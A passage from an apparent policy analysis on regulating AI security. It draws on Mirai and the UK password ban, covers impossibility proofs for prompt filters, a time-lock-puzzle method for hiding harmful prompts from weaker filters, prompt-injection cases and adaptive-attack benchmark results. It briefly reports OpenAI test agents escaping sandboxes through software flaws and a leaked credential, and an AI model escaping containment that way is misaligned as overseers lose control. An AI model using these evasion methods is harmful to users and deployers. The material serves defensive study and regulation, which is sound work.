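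A computer has checked the proofs, so the open question is how well their assumptions fit real systems. The impossibility result no longer holds if any one assumption is dropped. In the example, a filter that replaces every prompt from 0.5 upwards with the prompt 0 is complete and leaves safe prompts alone, but it is not continuous. A filter that turns every prompt into the same safe one is continuous and complete, but it is useless because it changes safe prompts too.

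Many real filters are not continuous, because they either pass a prompt or block it. Text is also made of separate characters, so one prompt cannot change smoothly into another. Bhatt and colleagues therefore prove a version of the result for finite sets, which shows that a filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every response safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a defect, since such a filter is meant to replace attacks with something harmless. The main drawback is that anyone who wants a record of the attack must make it before the filter runs.

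A failure exactly at the threshold may not matter much either. If the borderline response is a polite refusal, the theorem is, in the paper's own words, "true but harmless". A stronger result covers cases where the harm score rises steeply. A filter that changes prompts only gradually can lower the score only gradually, so where the score rises faster than the filter can lower it, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe.

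Bhatt and colleagues tested their theorem on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, by mapping 82 kinds of prompt according to how indirectly they ask for something harmful and how much authority they claim. The theorem predicted that three kinds would stay unsafe under one smooth filter. All three did, along with 65 others, but the researchers had designed this filter to move prompts almost sideways on the map instead of towards safety. Filters that could jump far enough across the map left no unsafe prompts. The experiment is consistent with the theorem and illustrates how much the result depends on the filter being continuous. The researchers say their result does not cover filters that reject prompts, filters on the model's output, better training or human review.

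### Filters weaker than the model

The trilemma does not apply to a filter that blocks prompts outright, but such a filter has to use much less computing power than the model it protects. A filter as capable as the model would need about as much computing power, and someone would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gap in computing power can be enough to hide a harmful prompt from the filter.

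The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a 1996 cryptographic tool that is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two prime numbers. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 7 × 11 = 77, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise r to the power 2¹⁰ = 1024, and the maker can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. In a real puzzle, n is too large for anyone to find the primes with known methods, and the maker can choose as large a t as they like to make solving slower. Cryptographers believe the squarings have to happen one after another, so extra computers don't help.

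In the proof, an attacker uses the answer to such a puzzle as the key to encrypt a harmful request. The attacker then encodes the puzzle and the encrypted request in the arbitrary wording choices of an innocent-looking prompt. These choices look random to a filter without enough time to solve the puzzle, so the prompt looks like any other. The model has enough time, so it solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

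The theorem shows that such a model can exist, and Ball and colleagues built theirs to detect these puzzles and act on them. They concede that it is contrived, but reply that seemingly artificial weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, a thief used one to take more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence about the models on sale. Even with those models, though, a filter that uses less computing power than the model behind it may fail to interpret text that the model can interpret.

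Ball and colleagues also consider filters that check the model's response. Even a filter stronger than the model can fail, but only if harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. An agent's attempt to send a password file to a stranger is much easier to recognise as harmful than the business plan.

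*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes a more sweeping claim by applying Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI safeguards. However, the unprovable statement in its proof is about the length of computer programs, not whether an attack succeeds.

### How much follows from the proofs

All these results concern perfect prevention. A proof that some attack must succeed does not establish how rare successful attacks are, which could be one prompt in ten or one in a trillion, or how long one takes to find, which could be an afternoon or a thousand years. Two companies could both fall short of perfect prevention while one suffers a thousand times as many successful attacks as the other, and a regulator has good reason to care about that difference.

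A company can still prevent some attacks by using a simpler system. It can reject every message that does not fit a fixed form, though this also turns away some legitimate ones. It can also limit what an AI agent can do. If an agent that reads email cannot send anything out, an attacker who fully controls the model still cannot make it forward the mailbox.

Limiting an agent's actions does not help when the answer itself causes the harm. Rescorla mentions that in 2025 a researcher found 18 scientific papers containing hidden instructions that told any AI reviewer to give a positive review. A journal could remove every tool from its reviewing model and still receive a biased review. For systems that advise on hiring, credit or medical treatment, a biased answer may be the main danger, so a company has to rely more on the model's resistance to such instructions and on human checks.

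### The case that attacks will become rare enough

Many people accept that some attacks will always succeed but think this matters less than the theorems suggest. OpenAI writes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it expects to keep lowering the risk and making attacks harder. The company trained a model to attack its own browser agent. This model can try an attack in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, and improve the attack before using it. In one test, it planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent to resist the attacks that worked.

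OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) also argues that companies already face a similar problem with human employees. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers' lies will succeed, so the employer caps refunds and flags suspicious cases. Spotting a well-written prompt injection is as hard as spotting a lie, and the necessary context is often missing. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist such manipulation better than a person would, but says that using one will not always be feasible or affordable.

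Recent tests support some of this optimism. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Schneier (2026) accepts that prevention is impossible in general but sees rapid progress in specific cases. The article quotes a test in which a single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. Safeguards outside the model also help. VentureBeat reports that they cut the success rate of attack attempts on an earlier Anthropic browser agent from 31.5% to 0.5%.

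Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a public contest to extract a secret from an AI assistant by email, in which all 6,000 attempts failed. Willison believes that AI companies' training is making attacks much harder, but would still not use an agent where an attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 6,000 failures would still be consistent with a success rate of about 1 in 2,000. At that rate, an agent service that received a million hostile emails of the same quality could suffer about 500 successful attacks.

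The comparison with employees is also weak because copies of a model share the same weights. An attack that works on one copy may work on all of them until the developer changes something, whereas a company's employees rarely all fall for the same trick on the same day. The optimists are probably right about everyday uses where failures are rare, do little harm and can be reversed. Their case is weakest for agents that can do large or permanent damage, and OpenAI's own refund example relies on a cap that the worker cannot lift.

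### A duty to prevent and a duty of effort

A company breaches a duty to prevent something if it happens, however careful the company was, but breaches a duty of effort only if it did less than the rule required. Lawyers in France and some other countries call the first an obligation of result and the second an obligation of means. For a company that sells an email agent, some possible wordings would work as follows.

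| Wording of the duty | What breaches it | Can the company comply? |
|---|---|---|
| "must prevent prompt injection" | One successful attack | Not reliably, unless it withdraws the agent |
| "must prevent payments above $100 without the user's approval" | One such payment | Yes, with a limit outside the model |
| "must block all known attacks" | One success by a listed attack | Largely, but new wordings fall outside the duty |
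| "must take appropriate measures" | Measures too weak for the risk | Yes |
| "must use state-of-the-art protection" | Protection that lags behind the best available | Yes, if the duty concerns methods |

No company knows how to fully prevent prompt injection, so a law requiring it would in practice ban agents that read strangers' text and act on it. Lawmakers who want such a ban for some uses should write it explicitly. If the agents stay on the market under such a law, almost every company selling them will eventually break it, and the authorities will have to choose whom to punish. Companies would also have a reason not to search for attacks on their own products, because any attack they found would be evidence against them.

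Companies can meet some duties to prevent harm. For example, a company can comply with a rule that no agent may pay out more than $100 without approval by writing a few lines of ordinary software that refuse larger payments, whatever the model outputs. The software could have a flaw, but engineers can find and repair it. A company could likewise meet a duty to prevent SQL injection by using parameterised queries. The phrase "take measures to" can also change the duty, since "must take measures to prevent prompt injection" is most naturally read as a duty of effort, with prevention as its aim.

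A rule that requires "appropriate" cybersecurity, as Article 15 of the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems, can be met because it allows for residual risk and can vary with the stakes. Such a rule can still be strict. If an agent would have access to a hospital's records or a company's bank account, the only appropriate measure may be to withhold that access. But the term is vague, so a company can call almost any filter appropriate until a regulator, a standard or a court rules it out. After an attack, the company may also defend itself by citing proofs that some attacks cannot be fully prevented. Those proofs would help to explain why an attacker was able to manipulate the model, but they would not justify giving the model unlimited access to a mailbox.

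Companies can meet a "state of the art" requirement if the phrase means the best methods reasonably available at the time. The requirement then becomes stricter as defences improve, without a new law. If it means matching the best test result any company has achieved, only the leader and its closest rivals can comply, and a small developer may have no way to catch up. Lawmakers should also specify that the phrase covers the whole system, because even the best available filter may still let attacks through. A company that installed that filter but ignored known ways of limiting the damage would meet the standard in only one part of its product.

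## Banning known faults: baseline requirements

A rule can require complete prevention of a fault when a complete defence exists. The standard example is the shared factory password. Many makers of cameras, routers and video recorders used to give every unit of a model the same login, so anyone who knew it could get into any unit whose owner had not changed it. A ban on shared passwords is a baseline requirement, which is a rule that every product must include or exclude a named feature. An inspector can check compliance by comparing two units of the same model.

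### A list of 62 logins

Mirai, malware (hostile software) that spread in 2016, showed how much damage this one fault could do. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs how it worked. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs picked at random from a list of 62. If a pair worked, the infected device reported it to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai on the new device.

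Mirai's first infections appeared on 1 August 2016. It had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and about 64,500 within 20 hours, and later settled at between 200,000 and 300,000. Its operators used the devices to flood targets with traffic. In September they attacked the blog of Brian Krebs, a security journalist, with 35 times the traffic of the average attack on that site. An attack in October disrupted Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, which in turn disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The owners of the infected cameras and routers probably noticed little, since the attacks harmed other people.

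Unique passwords defeat this method. Suppose that a device's login is on the list and that Mirai is equally likely to pick any pair. Each visit then succeeds with probability 10/62, or about 16%, and after ten visits the chance of infection is 1 − (52/62)¹⁰, or 83%. If each device instead has its own random password of eight lower-case letters and digits, there are 36⁸ possibilities, about 2.8 trillion, so ten guesses succeed about once in 280 billion visits. A longer list would barely help the attacker, since later versions of Mirai used 371 different passwords between them, still a tiny fraction of 2.8 trillion. In *Inside Mirai the infamous IoT Botnet*, Bursztein (2017) recommends ending default logins so that attackers can no longer compile a master list.

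The Mirai study suggests that default logins caused only some of the 600,000 infections at Mirai's peak, although Bursztein, who worked on the study, attributes them all to default logins. Mirai reached 600,000 only in late November 2016, after one version had begun to exploit a software flaw in home routers. A ban on default passwords would not have stopped that version. Deutsche Telekom, the German internet provider whose customers were hit hardest, repaired its routers quickly because it could update them automatically. Antonakakis and colleagues called random passwords only "a first step" and expected attackers to turn to software flaws next.

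### The British and Californian rules

The UK banned shared passwords through its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) regime, which took effect on 29 April 2024. The regime grew out of a voluntary 2018 code with 13 guidelines. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. The UK then made three of the 13 guidelines compulsory in *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023).

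| Subject | What the maker must do | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Give each unit its own password, or let the user set one | The user may choose a weak password |
| Reports of flaws | Publish a contact, and say when people who report a flaw will get a reply and updates | How fast the maker must repair the flaw |
| Security updates | Publish the date until which updates will continue, and never bring it forward | How long that period must be |

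The password rule blocks several ways of evading it. A maker may not number its passwords ("password1", "password2"), take them from public information, or derive them from serial numbers without proper encryption. A final clause bans any other password that is guessable by the standards of good industry practice, so even this very specific rule requires some expert judgement in borderline cases. These conditions apply only to passwords the maker assigns, so an owner who chooses "123456", which was on Mirai's list, makes the device vulnerable to Mirai again. Bursztein suggests limiting login attempts to reduce that danger.

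Only the password rule blocks a class of attack. The other two rules produce information that helps researchers report flaws and lets buyers compare one aspect of security they could not see before.

Enforcement begins with a statement of compliance, in which the maker declares that its product meets the rules. No outside body has to test the product first. The statement must accompany the product, though it can be digital, and the maker must keep a copy for ten years or the support period, whichever is longer. Importers and retailers also have duties, which matters when the maker is overseas. A maker that learns of a failure must take reasonable steps to fix it, warn its importers and distributors, and if necessary stop sales and tell customers.

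The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), can order a company to comply, stop selling a product or recall it. The maximum fine is £10m or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and OPSS can add up to £20,000 for each day a breach continues, according to *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a report for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its guidance for businesses, *Regulations*, the government promises a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach that takes account of how new the law is. The guidance also lists exemptions, including most laptops, medical devices, smart meters and cars.

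California's law on connected devices took effect in 2020, four years before the regime that DSIT describes as the world's first legislation on the security of consumer connectable products. The California law, passed in 2018, requires makers to give connected devices "reasonable" security features. *Governance of the Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020) describes it as one of the first US rules to put this burden on the makers of all consumer devices. Under the law, a unique password or a forced password change at first use counts as reasonable for devices that people can log into from outside the home network.

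The two laws have much the same password requirements but differ on everything else. California's "reasonable" standard can cover faults that no lawmaker thought of in 2018, whereas the UK has to amend its regulations to add a fourth requirement. But manufacturers can quickly confirm for themselves that they comply with the UK rules. They cannot be sure that they have met California's standard until a court or an official decides.

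### Compliance and its effects

The evidence on compliance comes mostly from the months around the British deadline. DSIT's researchers identified 394 makers and surveyed 33 of them between November 2023 and April 2024. Of the 33, 52% said that all their products already met the password rule, 58% had published a contact for reporting flaws, and 27% had published a support period. For each rule, at least 85% expected to comply by the deadline. They found the rules easy to follow, except the one on support periods, and worried more about having to scrap old stock.

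These figures probably overstate compliance, because some makers refused to take part for fear of revealing that they did not comply. The researchers also checked public information on 70 companies and found evidence of a reporting contact at only about a third. However, 18% of the surveyed makers said the password rule was not relevant to them, so the 52% figure does not mean that the rest were shipping shared passwords.

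SafeShark, a testing company, checked 124 products in 24 hours during the week the rules took effect and failed 92 of them. Its announcement, carried by Vigilance Security Magazine, reports that 41% of makers' websites described how to report a flaw and that a quarter of product pages gave a support date. SafeShark sells testing, so it benefits from alarming results, and the announcement does not explain how it chose the products. But anyone can check whether a web page contains a date, and DSIT's researchers had also found many companies' public information incomplete. More importantly, SafeShark gives no separate result for passwords, the only one of the three rules that blocks an attack.

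Neither study measures whether shared passwords or infections have become rarer since the bans. A more recent analysis, Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026), finds that attackers still get into routers, recorders and cameras with default logins. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, counted about 117,000 exposed login pages for one type of home router and thinks that many of the owners have kept the factory settings. But an exposed login page does not prove that the factory password still works, and Censys did not compare devices sold before and after a ban.

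Worldwide counts are a poor test of these laws. The British rules apply only to products sold in the UK, while Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5% of Mirai's early infections. Cameras sold before the rules took effect also stay in use for years. A better test would compare the same maker's products in countries with and without a ban. The British government must publish its first review of the regulations by late April 2029, and it could commission such a comparison before then.

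Censys's findings do support the warning that attackers would move on to software flaws. Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai first identified in 2024, spreads by exploiting newly found flaws in device software. More than 500,000 machines still run Boa, a web server that its developers abandoned in 2005. Device makers often get Boa in software supplied by the chip's maker and may not know it is there. The password ban doesn't address any of these problems. It still has some value, because finding a new software flaw takes more skill than trying 62 logins. But the benefit of a rule that blocks one kind of attack depends on how easily attackers can switch to another.

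### A baseline for AI systems

ETSI has since written a similar list for AI, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. It sets out 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. Each principle has detailed provisions for developers, for the operators who build models into their services, and for whoever controls the data. The word "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

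The standard is voluntary. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, but adoption does not make it law. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no directive or regulation connected with the standard. A customer could require it in a contract, or a legislature could refer to it later.

An inspector could check many of the provisions, but few of them close a class of attack.

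| What the standard requires | Can an inspector check it? | Does it close a class of attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish cryptographic hashes of model components that others receive | Yes | Yes, tampering after publication, if recipients check the hashes |
| Keep non-public training data only in training and development environments | Yes | Yes, theft of that data from other environments |
| Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Yes | No |
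| Test every model for security before release | Yes | No, because the standard sets no pass mark |
| Tell operators and users about threats that the developer cannot resolve | Mostly | No |
| Protect confidential model weights in proportion to the risk | Only by judgement | No |
| Design systems to withstand attacks on the model | Only by judgement | No |

The rule on hashes most resembles the password ban. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The developer publishes the model's fingerprint, and the customer calculates it again after downloading the model. If an attacker has altered even one of the model's billions of weights in transit, the two fingerprints will differ. This check catches every alteration made after publication, but it does not help if someone corrupted the model during training, because the developer would then publish the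 corrupted model's fingerprint.

At the other extreme, developers and operators must ensure that their systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Literal compliance is impossible, as it would be with a duty to prevent prompt injection. The standard itself states that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems whatever controls a company applies. The provision therefore makes sense only as a duty to make an effort, and it does not specify how much effort is enough.

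Another provision partly answers that question by allowing operators to choose their controls based on cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". A company's tolerance normally reflects its own losses. In the earlier worked example, the firm accepted a 5% risk of a breach when 1% would have been best for everyone together. A standard based on the company's tolerance does not close that gap, so a law that adopted the standard would need to set a stricter risk level for systems that can harm outsiders.

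The duty to disclose unresolved threats can help buyers decide what an AI system should have access to. The developer of an email agent would have to tell the companies deploying it that prompt injection is still possible, and those companies would have to tell their users. A hospital could then decide to keep the agent away from patient records. But the notice would not help buyers choose between two agents, because both developers would have to give the same warning. To compare the agents, buyers would also need a measured success rate for attacks on each.

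The standard also covers some of what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026. It requires developers to create dedicated, technically separated environments for development and tuning, and to give each program only the access it needs. Unlike a rule for products on the market, this provision can apply to a prototype that the developer never releases. An inspector could reasonably have cited it to object to the service and credentials that OpenAI's sandboxes shared. OpenAI could have replied that the text mentions development and tuning but not tests of a model's hacking ability, so a binding version should name such tests.

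### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding and covers software as well as devices, so it can apply to an AI agent sold as a program. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The product requirements come later, and the Act is due to apply in full in December 2027, according to *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (2025).

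*Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025), the Danish standards body's published extract from the Act, first sets a general duty of effort that products have an "appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". It then lists more specific requirements, which apply depending on the maker's risk assessment.

One baseline requirement is that products must normally be secure in their default configuration. For a camera, that can mean no open remote login. For an AI agent, it might mean that the ability to delete files or send money is off until the user turns it on. An inspector can check this by installing the agent and looking at its default settings. An agent with few abilities switched on can do less harm if someone manipulates the model, though the requirement would not prevent the manipulation itself.

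Another baseline requirement is that makers may not put products on the market with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". For ordinary software, this duty has a clear limit on any given day, because engineers keep public lists of known flaws and a maker can check every component against them before shipping. That check should catch abandoned software such as Boa if a listed flaw is exploitable in the product. It does not protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

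It is much less clear how this requirement applies to prompt injection, which developers know about and attackers can exploit. If it counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, nobody may sell an agent in the EU that reads strangers' text. If it does not, the Act's most concrete security rule does not cover the best-known weakness of AI agents. The words "where applicable" make a total ban unlikely, but they also let makers argue that the rule never applies to a model's behaviour. Officials could treat a weakness as a known exploitable vulnerability only if a specific fix for it exists. A maker would then have to fix a tool that runs commands without checking permissions, while the model's general susceptibility to hostile text would come under the duty to provide appropriate security.

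### Proof as a requirement

Nobody can list every undiscovered software flaw, but engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove that a program has no flaws of a particular type. Suppose a calendar program stores ten appointments and someone asks it for number 11. A careless program may read whatever comes next in the computer's memory, which could be a password. A tester might try numbers 1, 5 and 10 and miss the flaw. A proof establishes that the program never reads beyond the tenth appointment, whatever number anyone enters.

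Such proofs used to take far too much work for most software. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this because language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs. A small, trusted program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so a model that makes things up does no harm and has to try again.

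In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are code that many other programs reuse. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes, and Anthropic's model Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each proof establishes that the test program finishes normally, without a crash or a memory error, for inputs under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never have covered them all. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it sometimes had to repair the code before it could prove anything.

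The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 1.5 million per library. No inspector could read that much, but an inspector would only need to run the checker and read the statement at the top, which sets out what the proof establishes and under which assumptions.

A law could set a new kind of baseline by requiring any company whose product opens files from strangers to supply a checkable proof that no file up to a stated size can cause a memory error. The proof would bound memory errors in the code it covers, though not unknown software flaws as a whole. The duty should fall on the company selling the product, since volunteers with no budget for compliance maintain many open-source libraries.

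Whether such a law is worth having depends on the price of what it requires. In the worked example, a mandate for a fix that removed the whole risk of a breach mattered mainly at prices between $4m and $20m. A real proof removes only part of the risk, so both limits would be lower. As proofs get cheaper, some that cost too much today would fall within that lower range, and others would become cheap enough for a well-informed firm to buy without a law.

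Requiring such proofs everywhere based on one project would be premature. The October proofs assume a simplified model of the Linux operating system on a RISC-V processor, a type that few servers use, and they cover only particular entry points, not every way of using a library. They also do not show that the code does the right thing. A program that sends a confidential file to the wrong person and then closes normally would still pass. Kleppmann expects that writing the specification, the exact statement of what a program should do, will become the hard part.

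The main obstacle for an AI model is that no one has a usable specification for "follows only its owner's instructions", and Pant and colleagues argue that a model of the usual design could not guarantee even a simpler property. The ordinary software around a model, such as a spending limit, an access check or a sandbox, is more promising because engineers can specify it. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in this sort of software. A proof that the code had no memory errors would have stopped them only if the flaws were of that type, and it would not have made a leaked credential unusable. Engineers would also need to prove a property closer to their goal, such as that no program inside the sandbox can reach a machine outside it. If they left the shared service out of that statement, the checker would accept the proof and the agents could still get out.

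## What a security test can certify

Nobody can yet prove that an AI model follows only its owner's instructions, but engineers can test how often it fails. A performance standard sets the test result a product must reach and leaves the method to the maker. Car safety is the best-known success of this approach, but it succeeded under conditions that AI security does not share.

### Crash tests

The US Congress passed the main federal law on vehicle safety in 1966, and the first standards under it took effect in 1968. Standard 208 deals with protecting people in a crash. In one of its tests, engineers belt dummies full of sensors into the front seats and run the car into a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour. The standard limits what may happen to the dummies' heads, chests and legs. For the head, engineers calculate

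a²·⁵ × t

where a is the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), over a period of t seconds. They look for the period of up to 0.015 seconds that gives the highest value, which may not exceed 700. An average of 70 g over 0.015 seconds gives about 615, which passes, while 80 g gives about 859, which fails. The maker can meet the limit with a better airbag, a softer dashboard or a front end that crumples more gradually.

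In a conformity assessment, a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets its requirements. US car makers do their own assessments and need no approval before selling. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, then buys some cars from dealers and repeats the tests. If a car fails, NHTSA can order a recall.

In a 2015 study for NHTSA, Charles Kahane estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,500 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. He first estimated how much each technology reduces the risk of death, for example by comparing cars built shortly before and after its introduction. He then used records of people who had died to calculate how many more would have died without the technology. If belts reduce the risk by 45%, then for every 55 people who died wearing one,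 about 100 would have died without it, so belts saved about 45. Kahane removed the technologies from the calculation one at a time to avoid counting anyone twice.

The total overstates what the standards achieved on their own. It includes the effect of equipment that makers installed before any rule required it. Belts also help only the people who wear them, and people wear them partly because of state laws. But even a fraction of 613,500 would be a very large effect.

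A fixed crash test can predict safety on the road because crashes do not adapt to cars. Real collisions vary, but when engineers strengthen a car against head-on impacts, other drivers do not start looking for angles where it is still weak. A test that was informative ten years ago is therefore still informative.

Car makers, however, can adapt to the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, began crashing cars so that only the front corner on the driver's side hit the barrier. Makers soon improved their results. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one performed as well. An AI developer can similarly adapt by training a model on the attacks in a public test.

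### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft maker, unlike a US car maker, needs official approval before it can sell a new model. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

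During development, Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful, increasing how far it could move the plane's horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not share that result with the FAA.

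Delegation alone does not explain the failure, since self-certification has worked reasonably well for cars. NHTSA can check a carmaker's claims by buying a car and crashing it, whereas the FAA depended on Boeing for the facts it needed to question Boeing's analysis. Boeing also changed the design after officials had assessed it. Both problems could easily arise with AI, because developers hold most of the evidence about their models and can replace a model or connect a new tool to an agent long after testing.

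### Fixed and adaptive attacks

People who attack AI agents can study the defences and revise their attacks in response. These revised attacks are called adaptive attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference such revision makes for browser agents, which read web pages and act on them for a user.

The researchers, some of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, started from pages that a browser agent had read in ordinary use between September 2025 and September 2026. Their collection has 38,675 attacked pages, including 32,187 with prompt injections that somebody had placed on the live web. For the attack tests, they drew 1,024 tasks and ran seven models as agents in a sandbox. Each task began with the original injection. If it failed, other AI models examined what the agent had done and revised the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all. Software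 reset the sandbox each time and checked whether the attacker had reached a goal fixed in advance.

The attack success rates below are shares of tasks, not of attempts. The last column is calculated from the first-attempt rate and is not a result from the paper.

| Model | First attempt, original text | Within 64 adaptive attempts | Ceiling for 64 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
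| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 32% |

An attacker who gets 64 tries will succeed more often than one who gets a single try, even without learning anything. The last column shows how much more often. If every try against GPT-5.5 had the same independent chance of 0.49%, all 64 would fail with probability 0.9951⁶⁴, or about 73%, so at least one would succeed on about 27% of tasks. This is an upper limit, because if some tasks are easier to attack than others, many of the successes will be on tasks where the attacker has already succeeded.

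GPT-5.5's rate of 65% is far above that ceiling, so the attacker must have improved its attempts. The 0.49% represents only five tasks, so the true rate could be higher, but even 1.1%, near the top of the plausible range, would raise the ceiling only to about 51%. The attacker's learning also clearly mattered against Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.

The calculation is less conclusive for the other four models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate is almost exactly what independent tries could give. Sonnet 5's is well below that ceiling, perhaps because the attacks that worked at first were on a few unusually easy tasks. Learning may still have helped against these models, but that cannot be established from these figures.

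A fixed test can also rank products in the wrong order. Suppose a law had allowed a browser agent on the market only if the original injections succeeded on less than 1% of tasks. GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 would have passed, Kimi K2 comfortably, even though it resisted the adaptive attacks worst. Sonnet 5, which resisted them best, would have failed. Buyers who relied on such a certificate might therefore have been worse off than if it had not existed.

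The results also depend on what the attacker wants. Some goals only required a change in the agent's answer, while others required the agent to change something in the application, such as a file or a message. The adaptive attacks achieved 40.57% of the first kind of goal and 7.90% of the second against Sonnet 5, and 81.43% and 28.52% against GPT-5.5. A single success rate would hide this difference, which matters to someone deciding whether to let an agent send email.

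The measured success rate also depends on what the test counts as success. In a separate test, Sonnet 5 both recognised the attack when asked to look for one and followed the injection when carrying out the task on 19.74% of all pages with valid results. That is almost ten times the first-attempt rate in the table, probably because another model judged whether Sonnet 5 had followed the injection at all, while the sandbox checked whether the attacker had achieved a specific goal. The result is also a reason not to certify an agent on its ability to recognise attacks.

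### Twelve defences and a pop-up test

Chen and colleagues built on *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It re-examined twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

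Two of these defences add text to a prompt to keep the model focused on the user's request. Attacks from a standard test collection succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other.

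Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it took. That is a sensible way to test a claim of robustness, but a regulator also needs to know how much work an attack takes. A defence that raises the cost of an attack from $1 to $10,000 may stop most criminals even if a determined expert can always get through. The success rates cannot be used to rank the defences because they come from different tests.

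An attacker can need only a few attempts to get past a defence. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on copies of ten websites to which they had added misleading pop-ups. The attacker knew how each defence worked, but not the weights of the models involved, and had up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as typing into a fake login page, before the defence raised an alarm. The average success rate was about 92%, both across ten defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and across eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links.

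Attacks developed against one agent also worked on others without further changes. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a copy of one product and use it against another, so limiting the number of attempts against a single product may give a false sense of security.

### The figures developers publish

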